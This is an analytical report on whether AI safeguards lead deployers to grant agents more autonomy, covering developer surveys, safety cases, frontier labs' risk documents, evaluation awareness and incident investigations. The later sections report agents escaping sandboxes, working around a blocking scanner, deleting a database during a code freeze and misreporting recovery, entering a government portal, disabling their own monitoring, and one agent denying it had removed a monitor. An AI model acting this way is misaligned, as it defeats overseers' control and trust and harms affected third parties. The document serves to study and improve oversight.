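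One developer argued that if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything they wanted, they could treat the code as a "complete black box" and stop reading it. This reasoning uses a safeguard to justify less review, and it is sound as long as the guarantee holds. But programmers in Dissanayake's experiment missed most of the defects that their tests didn't detect. Another developer in the interviews still read and approved every line. Most of the developers interviewed were giving agents small tasks at the time, so they lost little by not watching.

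In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 developers work with agents on their own projects and asked them to draw how they supervised the agents. The developers distinguished monitoring an agent from waiting for it, and some treated waiting as a normal part of the job. While waiting, some supervised other agents, and one watched YouTube.

The researchers also analysed 102 Reddit discussions in which developers described how they had made longer waits possible. Some wrote detailed plans that they said let agents run for days without interruption. Others had one agent check another's work and send it back until no problems remained. One used models from different companies because each had its own blind spots. Another built a system that let two agents exchange messages but froze the exchange and alerted the developer if anything odd happened.

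These developers said that planning and automatic review let them supervise less, and some said they used the free time to run more agents. But Park and colleagues picked the discussions with the most material about supervision, so their sample can't show how common this is. They also didn't count errors, so it is unclear how well the agents checked each other's work.

### What auditing and monitoring catch

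Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine research tasks. In one task, an agent had to label each frame of a video of a walking fruit fly by whether a leg was on the ground or swinging forward. As a quick check, the lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over time. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines didn't alternate, the agent was working from bad data.

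This check could miss a different error. The programming language Python counts from zero, while MATLAB, another language, counts from one. An agent that moves data between them without correcting for this shifts every label by one frame. The program still runs and the lines on the plot still alternate, so studying the plot more closely would not reveal the error. A researcher would need another check, such as comparing a few labels with the video.

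When an agent used one fly to represent a group, auditing caught the mistake, which a check of the final answer had missed. But these were test runs by scientists who knew the correct method and whose job was to look for failures. A company using agents for live work would probably catch fewer mistakes.

Many developers don't keep the records that such an audit needs. Only 20% of the people in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions, while 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions and 53% restricted what agents could access. In Salerno's survey, 58% wanted lasting activity records, but 42% already skipped some of the agent's displayed reasoning because they were short of time, tired or overwhelmed by information. Many developers say they would give agents more autonomy if companies provided better logs, but they may leave most of those logs unread.

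Experience may also give people too favourable a view of their safeguards. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) identified 23 kinds of failure from Reddit posts, such as agents exceeding their authority or misreporting what they had done, and asked 73 experienced users to rate them. The users thought the more severe failures were harder to notice. If they are right, the failures people remember are mostly the milder ones, and a deployer could give an agent more autonomy than a safeguard covers for months while believing the safeguard catches nearly everything. However, the ratings are opinions about described scenarios, and the study did not measure how often users noticed real failures.

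### Companies that hold agents back

These surveys mostly asked individual developers, who may decide what to approve but not what their company allows. The best evidence on agents in commercial use suggests that practitioners deploy them cautiously. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues, who surveyed 306 practitioners and examined 20 cases in detail. In 68% of cases, agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Practitioners deliberately limited autonomy to keep their systems stable.

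So companies don't automatically give agents as much freedom as the technology permits. But the figures are at least a year old, and agents have improved greatly since. A ten-step limit is also a poor measure of the stakes, because an agent can delete a database in a single step.

Many individual developers also report firm limits. In Salerno's survey, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrative control of their computer. If they keep to these limits whatever safeguards they have, risk compensation won't lead them to grant the most dangerous permissions.

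We can't tell from a company's caution today how it will respond to a new monitor. Philip Trammell's model and Rune Elvik's work on drivers both suggest that companies held back by fear of a disaster will compensate most. But a company whose agents fail too often to be useful has little reason to give them more work because a monitor blocks their worst mistakes. Pan and colleagues found that reliability was practitioners' biggest difficulty, and it was also the most common request in Wu's survey. For many deployers, making agents more reliable may therefore increase autonomy more than improving safeguards would.

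## Safety cases and the deployment decisions built on them

A company that has restricted an agent's autonomy needs a basis for deciding when to expand it. Companies in nuclear power, military aviation and offshore oil often base comparable decisions on a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI developers have begun to write similar documents about their models. These are relevant mainly to the second claim, that autonomy exceeds what the safeguards cover, because a good safety case lets a reader compare an agent's autonomy directly with its safeguards.

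### A small example and how it expires

Suppose an insurance company wants an agent to fix bugs in its billing software overnight. A safety case for this, with invented numbers, might contain the following:

- Claim: no more than three serious defects a year will reach customers.
- Argument: the agent works in a sandbox and can't change the live software, so every change has to pass a human reviewer, who will catch most serious defects.
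- Evidence: in a trial, 2% of the agent's changes contained a serious defect, and reviewers caught 45 of 50 planted defects. Engineers spent two weeks trying to break out of the sandbox and failed.
- Operating conditions: one named model, 1,000 changes a year, the same team of reviewers, and no access to the live software.

The agent would introduce 20 serious defects a year, and if reviewers caught 90% of them, two would reach customers. That is within the limit, but the 90% estimate comes from only 50 planted defects. The true catch rate could be as low as 79%, in which case about four would reach customers. The company could plant more defects to measure the rate better, or start with 700 changes a year, which would keep the expected number reaching customers at about three even if reviewers caught only 79%.

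A safety case depends on its operating conditions as much as on its evidence. The next table shows what could happen if the company changed one of those conditions and kept relying on the old safety case.

| Change | Serious defects a year | Share reviewers catch | Reach customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 90% | 2 |
| Five times as many changes, same reviewers | 100 | 70% | 30 |
| Agent may release its own code | 20 | 0% | 20 |
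| New model with half as many defects | 10 | 60% | 4 |

The last row is the easiest to overlook because nobody is likely to object to a better model. But the company tested its reviewers on the old model's mistakes, and if the new model's mistakes are harder to spot, more of them reach customers.

For general-purpose AI, even writing down the operating conditions is difficult. A model's abilities depend on the tools and software around it. Ziosi and colleagues also found that most organisations don't systematically list the ways someone could misuse a system. A developer can describe the billing agent's job in a paragraph, but can't describe everything that a million customers will do with the same model.

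Some arguments may also stop holding as models improve. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that a model can't do severe harm by scheming against its developers if it is bad at evading oversight and at reasoning about its own situation. They built 16 tests of these abilities, and none of the models they tried reached a worrying level. The argument doesn't depend on a monitor, but it holds only while models keep failing the tests.

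### The Nimrod and the assumption of safety

In September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, probably because fuel had reached a very hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the aircraft only the year before. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident.

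He found that everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. BAE Systems left open about 40% of the hazards it had identified and left about 30% unclassified, but the Ministry of Defence and its independent adviser still accepted the work.

The Nimrod's long record was weak evidence about the risk of a rare fire in an ageing, modified aircraft. A company whose agents have run for six months without a serious incident has similarly weak evidence about rare disasters. If each run had a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in disaster, the company would have about an 82% chance of completing 20,000 runs without one, so a clean record would hardly help it distinguish that risk from no risk at all.

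Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the safety case format itself encourages this mistake. Someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and tend to notice and trust evidence that fits. She preferred traditional hazard analysis, in which engineers look for ways a system could cause harm.

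Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander described a broader problem in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017). Some safety work increases people's confidence by more than it increases their knowledge. To see how, suppose managers think there is an 80% chance that an agent is safe enough to deploy, and a review would approve 95% of safe agents and 90% of unsafe ones. The agent passes. The chance that it is safe is then

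(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.81

or one percentage point more than before. If the review approved only 30% of unsafe agents, a pass would raise the figure to 93%. Both reviews might produce equally long documents and the same verdict, so managers who see only the pass can't tell how much they have learned. If they respond to the weak review by giving the agent much more autonomy, they are compensating for a safeguard that has barely reduced their uncertainty.

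### What defenders of safety cases reply

Advocates of safety cases had seen many of these faults themselves. Tim Kelly of the University of York, who developed a common notation for safety cases, warned in 2008 about the "apologetic" safety case, which avoids uncomfortable facts so that nobody has to redesign a finished product. He saw this as a misuse of the method, not a reason to abandon it. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but suggested renaming them "risk cases" and making them much shorter so that people would read and use them.

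Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby addressed confirmation bias in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Their method requires developers to look for "defeaters" (reasons why the argument might be wrong) and to investigate and record each one. In the billing example, one defeater would be that reviewers knew they were being tested and read more carefully than usual. The company could investigate this by planting defects without warning the reviewers.

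Advocates can also reply that companies will decide whether to deploy risky systems even if nobody writes a safety case. Without one, managers may rely on assumptions they have never written down, which outsiders can't challenge. Haddon-Cave could show exactly where the Nimrod analysis had gone wrong partly because its makers had documented it. Leveson's alternative is also incomplete, since a list of hazards doesn't by itself tell a manager whether to go ahead.

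There is little direct evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and supporters point to fewer serious oil and gas leaks in later years. But the government also moved offshore safety to a different regulator, and companies changed their equipment and procedures. No study appears to have separated the effect of the safety cases from the effects of other changes.

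Researchers could test whether flaws in a safety case change how much autonomy reviewers grant an AI agent. They could give experienced reviewers a set of safety cases, half of them with a planted flaw, such as a monitor that doesn't examine one of the agent's permissions, and ask how much autonomy each agent should have. If reviewers granted as much autonomy on the flawed cases as on the sound ones, that would suggest the safety cases reassured reviewers but didn't help them judge how much autonomy was safe.

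### How OpenAI divides its safeguards

Most AI developers don't yet claim to have full safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model improves by trial and error. OpenAI calls real safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

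Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained how the company decides what its models may do. A Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three stages, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
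| Research | Isolated computers without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring | Alignment alone can't yet prevent harm |
| Use by staff | The internet, Slack, source code and internal systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | The model can directly affect OpenAI's own systems |
| Public release | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation | Some users will try to make it cause harm |

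OpenAI considers alignment, meaning that the model itself behaves as its developers intend, too uncertain to rely on during research. It relies on alignment much more once staff start using the model, a step it describes as a major change in risk. To support the move, the company tests whether models try to get around security restrictions and replays records of real coding work to see how the models behave. The safety case for the extra access therefore depends heavily on how well those tests predict behaviour.

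OpenAI monitors all activity by frontier models at the research and staff stages, but that doesn't establish what share of harmful activity the monitoring detects. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't claim its sandboxes were impossible to breach. In July, one of its research models had escaped isolation and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

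OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That limit doesn't include the time needed to detect a problem and decide to intervene. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the work until about two and a half hours had passed.

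OpenAI now pauses work automatically when its monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet, which removes the slowest step. But if detection still took 15 minutes, a similar agent would have internet access for about that long. A deployer who planned for only 35 seconds would greatly underestimate what the agent could do.

### Anthropic's argument in eight claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes closer to the traditional form of a safety case. In the section on misalignment, Anthropic defends eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that they are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that shows up across many situations, and that its analysis of possible threats is sufficient.

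If such widespread, unnoticed misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The reassurance therefore comes mostly from the claim that the misalignment doesn't exist. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such misalignment is 1% and that safeguards would prevent 60% of the resulting catastrophes. The remaining risk is 0.4%. If weaker evidence could only justify an estimate of 5%, the remaining risk would be 2% with the same safeguards.

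Anthropic says it could be wrong if models have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, if their behaviour changes suddenly with scale, or if they recognise tests more often than it thinks. It also distinguishes safeguards that block an action from "asynchronous" monitoring, which examines activity afterwards. Asynchronous monitoring cannot protect against an irreversible action unless it catches an earlier step.

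Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes expanding this monitoring to most other kinds of work that advanced agents do inside the company. Anthropic was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Both measures imply that some internal agents had been running with less protection than others. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the August report, lists a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources among the problems Anthropic disclosed.

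A safeguard can also be missing from part of the system that a document describes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors. Anthropic published a risk report in February, while the filters were still off. This gap concerned misuse, not an agent's autonomy, and contractors may be less dangerous than the public. But finding it required checking where the classifiers were running, because testing the classifiers would not have revealed it.

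### One argument for several models

Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misalignment has risen slightly. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic raised it to "low" in August 2026. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the model on 1 September 2026, attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

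The August report mainly examined Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. Three weeks after Mythos 5.1, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on many tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 again rated the risk low, "as set out in our August 2026 Risk Report". Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, and its card also assesses misalignment risk as a change from the previous assessment.

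Updating an argument this way is reasonable if each new model differs only a little from the last, and Anthropic ran new tests each time. But several small changes can add up to a model quite unlike the one originally analyzed. A developer could guard against this by periodically asking whether the whole argument would convince someone who had never seen the earlier versions.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment was still low, but objected to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. METR, the testing organisation, had estimated that AI was speeding up such research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to three. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic had supported a similar decision by saying that its measures didn't show a sustained doubling. Because METR's estimate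 is so close to two, the verdict depends on whether the burden of proof falls on the developer or its critics. Anthropic was also judging its models against a threshold it had recently revised, in August.

Google DeepMind uses safety cases in a more limited way. In its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, it committed to reviewing a safety case before publicly releasing a model that had reached certain dangerous capabilities, and before large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. This rule doesn't cover models without those capabilities, but an ordinary model with access to a customer database could still do serious damage.

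### When models recognise tests and monitoring gets harder

All of these arguments depend on tests, which are becoming harder to interpret. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. If a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, the results provide little evidence about how it behaves elsewhere.

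Anthropic tries to measure evaluation awareness by examining a model's internal activity during automated tests of its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the model appeared to treat the situation as a test, and let this influence a real choice, in 43% of test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

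A rough calculation shows why the omission matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of all test transcripts, and never in the 43% where it acts on its suspicion. Its rate in the remaining 57% is then

1% / 0.57 = 1.75%

If those transcripts represent real use, the published figure is too low by a factor of 1.75, which a cautious developer could allow for. But the model may find the most serious tests the easiest to recognise. The remaining transcripts would then contain mainly minor temptations, and no simple correction would recover the rate of serious misbehaviour. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in an AISI test a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. This doesn't conflict with the 43% figure, because a model can consider that possibility without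 acting on it.

Monitoring during real use should help, because it doesn't depend on fooling the model with a test. Developers commonly use one AI model to watch another's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. A model is easier to catch cheating if it writes down its intention to do so. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the term "monitorability" for how well people can tell what a system is doing, and cautions that researchers have a poor understanding of how well many of the newer techniques work.

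Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that make monitoring possible in AISI's tests of new models. They found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected. If a safety case uses a monitor's recall on last year's model, that figure is probably too high for this year's. If recall fell from 90% to 80%, twice as many harmful actions would get through, even if the model had no more autonomy and attempted no more of them than before.

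Some monitors remain effective despite this trend. A network monitor can detect a connection to a forbidden address without understanding the model's reasoning, and OpenAI's monitors did catch the September escape. But a developer that holds autonomy constant while monitorability falls is taking more risk than its old safety case supports. To increase autonomy at the same time, it would need substantially better evidence from other sources.

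### Do the documents permit deployment or restrain it?

The strongest evidence of restraint comes from OpenAI. After the September escape, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, added two independent layers of blocking, and resumed without live internet access. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has also held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when they needed more time to meet its safety standards. These decisions slowed OpenAI down in a competitive market, and a company that wanted only paperwork could have avoided them.

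OpenAI had also slowed down in August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes this to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that OpenAI's coming model Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest model intended for release. It also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

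These pauses show that OpenAI will stop when it sees a failure, but they are weaker evidence that its safety cases prevent failures. The September pause, and partly the August one, came in response to incidents that had already happened. A safety case that worked as intended would have led someone to find the weakness and stop beforehand.

OpenAI's releases also fit the suspicion that safety documents serve to permit deployment. In August, a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity helped justify a pause. By November, OpenAI had released two models with that rating, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. It had strengthened its safeguards in between, so the releases may have been warranted. To check this, an outsider would need to know how much the new safeguards catch.

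OpenAI says that stronger requirements for evidence slow releases but give it more confidence to proceed. A good safety case should provide that confidence when a system is safe. But the same confidence also drives risk compensation, and it becomes dangerous when the evidence doesn't justify it. In its research, OpenAI already allows unusually large deployments inside its sandboxes, including one in which it set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. It cites such experiments as a reason for tighter controls.

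Anthropic's record is similarly mixed. It paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, resumed most of them with a new classifier, and kept some closed until staff could review them by hand. It also raised its estimate of misalignment risk and released Mythos 5.1 eighteen days later. "Low" risk may be acceptable, and refusing to release after every small increase would make the ratings useless in another way. But we can't judge how much the rating restrained Anthropic without knowing which rating would have stopped the release.

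AISI's own pause is a more convincing design. After AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests acted against real people, AISI stopped its riskiest tests and named three changes it would make before resuming: tighter internet controls, live monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designed the tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it made these changes and then resumed most of its work. Because AISI had published the conditions first, it couldn't easily choose them afterwards to fit what it had finished. However, it judged its own compliance, and it faced less commercial pressure than a company with a product to release.

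If safety documents limit autonomy, developers should sometimes reduce a model's access when the evidence gets worse, even without an incident. OpenAI's handling of less monitorable models could test this, because the company checks monitorability before it lets staff use a model outside isolation. If it kept a more capable but less monitorable model in research for longer, or gave the model fewer permissions, the review would be restraining deployment. If every such model moved on at the usual pace with a longer list of caveats, the review would look more like a justification for deployment.

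### What outsiders can't see

A published safety case shows the reasons a company gives for a decision, but not when it made the decision. Managers may have set the release date before anyone wrote the argument. The document would read the same whether the evidence had persuaded them or someone had gathered it afterward to justify their decision. Readers also can't count the proposals a company rejected in private, so they may underestimate its restraint as easily as they overestimate it.

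Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. Outsiders can't learn from these rules how often the leaders have rejected advice, or whether they usually did so to release a model or to hold one back.

Outside reviewers can catch weak reasoning, but they often work from what the developer gives them. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. METR (2026) also tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's API and received some further information. Anthropic could then edit METR's summary,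 with METR approving the final text. Neither arrangement would have let METR independently verify that a monitor was running on every internal agent.

Developers have started to give reviewers more access. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure workspace inside the company. The assessors can also talk with employees, and there is a procedure for settling disputes. If they could see planning documents too, they could compare when managers committed to a release with when the safety evidence arrived. They could then count how often the evidence changed the release date, the permissions or the model.

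## Accident and incident investigations

After an accident, investigators can sometimes obtain internal records that outside reviewers of a safety case rarely see. These records may show which safeguard a company had, what autonomy it gave the AI while relying on that safeguard, and which harmful actions the safeguard didn't cover. Investigators could also ask whether the safeguard was a reason for giving the AI that autonomy, but they seldom do, because their job is to explain the accident.

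### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to take over if necessary, but she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last few seconds before impact.

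The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed, so it didn't predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the software to delay braking for one second in such an emergency, in case of a false alarm. The design left the response to the operator, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. By the end of that second, the braking the software was allowed to use could no longer prevent the crash, so it sounded an alarm and began only a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

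An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Uber had other protections besides the operator, but had removed or neglected them:

| Protection | What Uber had done | What it might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's own emergency braking | Switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving | Avoided the crash in 17 of 20 simulated versions and cut the speed below 10 mph in the rest |
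| A second operator | Stopped using one in autumn 2017 | Could have watched the road and reminded the driver to do so |
| A camera facing the operator | Rarely reviewed the footage | Could have revealed phone use on earlier trips |

Volvo ran the simulations itself and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the first row may be too favourable. Uber also had a technical reason for switching the braking off, since the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

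The change from two operators to one is the closest this case comes to risk compensation. Originally, one person watched the road while another noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then fitted a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, and gave both jobs to one person. It told investigators this was an operational decision that let it run more test cars. The NTSB concluded that the change removed a layer of protection and gave the remaining operator more to do.

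The investigators established that Uber reduced its supervision because of a labour-saving tool, the tablet, rather than a safeguard. Uber used the time the tablet saved to test more cars, as David Woods's law of stretched systems would predict. The NTSB doesn't say that Uber felt able to drop the second operator because it had a camera watching the first. A second operator might not have prevented the crash, since two-person crews in Skitka's experiments were about as prone to automation bias as people working alone. But a colleague in the next seat would probably have objected to the operator watching a television show. Cruise, a rival company, was still using two people per car (Fortune, 2019).

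The NTSB called the operator's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. On her previous lap that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident. She had started a television show, which is more deliberate than a lapse of attention, and the NTSB accepted that she had chosen to be distracted. It also blamed Uber for failing to plan for complacency. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber acknowledged that it had underestimated how difficult the operators' job would be.

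The camera recorded footage that managers could review later, but they rarely did, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in under a year. Uber kept records only of checks that found a violation, so we can't tell how common phone use was. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

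When Uber resumed testing that December, it had restored the second operator and left Volvo's emergency braking on. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour, so it reduced the car's autonomy while improving the safeguards.

### A code freeze and a rollback at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, but it deleted his live database. It then reported that he couldn't restore the data by rolling back to an earlier version. Lemkin tried anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces.

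Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable". According to Fortune (2025), he said that Replit was separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and building a mode in which the agent could only plan. NDTV reports that he also said users could already restore Replit's backups with one click.

The agent could still change the live database during the freeze, so the freeze seems to have been an instruction rather than a technical limit, protecting the data only if the agent obeyed. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent later describing the freeze as a protection designed to prevent this kind of damage.

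The rollback did cover the deletion. Replit's documentation described it as including database changes, according to The Stack. The danger was that Lemkin would believe the agent and not try the rollback. A deployer should therefore test backups independently before giving an agent access to live data, rather than ask the agent whether they work.

The two men's posts don't settle whether Lemkin let the agent access live data because of the freeze or the rollback. Replit's design apparently gave the agent that access from the start, so Lemkin may never have made a separate decision about it. Masad promised a full review, which could clarify this. The engineer Jack Vanlightly described a similar case days later, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a user who was only experimenting with it. Both cases show that agents can be unreliable, but neither shows that a safeguard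 led anyone to take more risks.

### OpenAI pauses an agent and lets it back

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains more directly how a safeguard affected an agent's autonomy. It describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use of the model inside the company, with a sandbox to block outside access.

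During one test, the model got around the sandbox and posted its results on a public website, although its instructions were to post them only on Slack. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. In another case, the model worked around a scanner that had blocked its first attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions. OpenAI's existing controls mostly checked actions one at a time, so they could miss a harmful sequence whose individual steps looked acceptable.

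OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions better, and built a monitor that examines the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause its work. It tested these safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

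This is good evidence for the first claim, that safeguards lead deployers to grant more autonomy, although the extra training also helped to justify restoring access. The evidence that the restored autonomy was warranted is weaker. OpenAI tested the monitor on failures it already knew about, which provides little evidence of how well the monitor would catch new kinds of failure. The sample was also small: even if it had contained 20 serious cases and the monitor had caught all of them, the true miss rate for similar cases could still be as high as 14%. One of the "low-severity" misses was an unsuccessful attempt to reach other employees' computing resources without a good reason.

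Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing and publishing the details. But he objected that people now expect models to be misaligned and fix the problem only enough for the next deployment. A company that worked this way would give its agents nearly as much autonomy as its newest safeguard could handle.

### The Medicare portal and the late discovery

Before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI relied on the isolation of their test environment as the safeguard, according to ORX, an association that tracks operational risks. The company didn't know about the breach until a week later (Fortune, 2026).

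While reviewing older records after that attack, OpenAI found another breach. On 18 June, one of its models was researching Australian healthcare costs when it entered restricted parts of a government portal for Medicare statistics. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered this in mid-August, about eight weeks later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, nearly four weeks after that, by emailing a public inbox. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the delay was "way too long" (Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

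OpenAI and Albanese disagree about what the model did. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged that the model had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Albanese said that the model had also written files to a government server, which investigators were still examining in September. Neither side had evidence that the model had reached anyone's personal records.

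OpenAI could reconstruct the breach from its records, but they didn't help it stop the model in June. As at Uber, the company seems to have looked closely only after something else had gone wrong. It isn't clear from the published accounts why the model had enough internet access to reach the portal, or whether OpenAI allowed that access because it trusted its monitoring, so the Medicare breach is evidence of poor monitoring coverage but not of risk compensation.

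### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing ordinary engineering work had weakened the systems that monitored for misbehaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) dates one to 3 October. A researcher had told an agent not to post on Slack while it searched for employee feedback there. The agent treated the instruction as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. The monitor kept recording problems, but nobody received the alerts.

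OpenAI discovered the other case on 6 October. An agent that was moving a program removed its monitor to match the example it was copying. When the user asked, the agent denied removing it. According to *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026), OpenAI's systems didn't stop either run automatically, and neither case received the severity rating that immediately pages the security team.

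OpenAI had seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off (The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026)). It still monitored the agents, but not the software they had launched. If a company measures its monitor's coverage before deployment and then lets agents change the monitoring, actual coverage can quickly fall below the measured level.

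If agents sometimes switch off a monitor, the share of harmful actions it stops while running overstates the share it stops overall. The size of the error depends on why agents switch it off. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the agents misunderstood their instructions or tend to avoid monitoring. Suppose a monitor stops 72% of harmful actions while running, and agents switch it off in 1% of runs. If harmful actions are spread evenly across runs, the monitor still stops about 71% of them. But if agents tend to switch it off when they are about to misbehave, and half of all harmful actions occur in those runs, it stops only 36%.

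OpenAI already required another safeguard, Auto-review, for all internal use of Codex, and expected it to block attempts to get around security measures. After these cases, the company gave Auto-review specific instructions about monitoring. Auto-review had made OpenAI more confident about long unsupervised tasks in general, but the company hasn't said that this confidence explains what these two agents could do.

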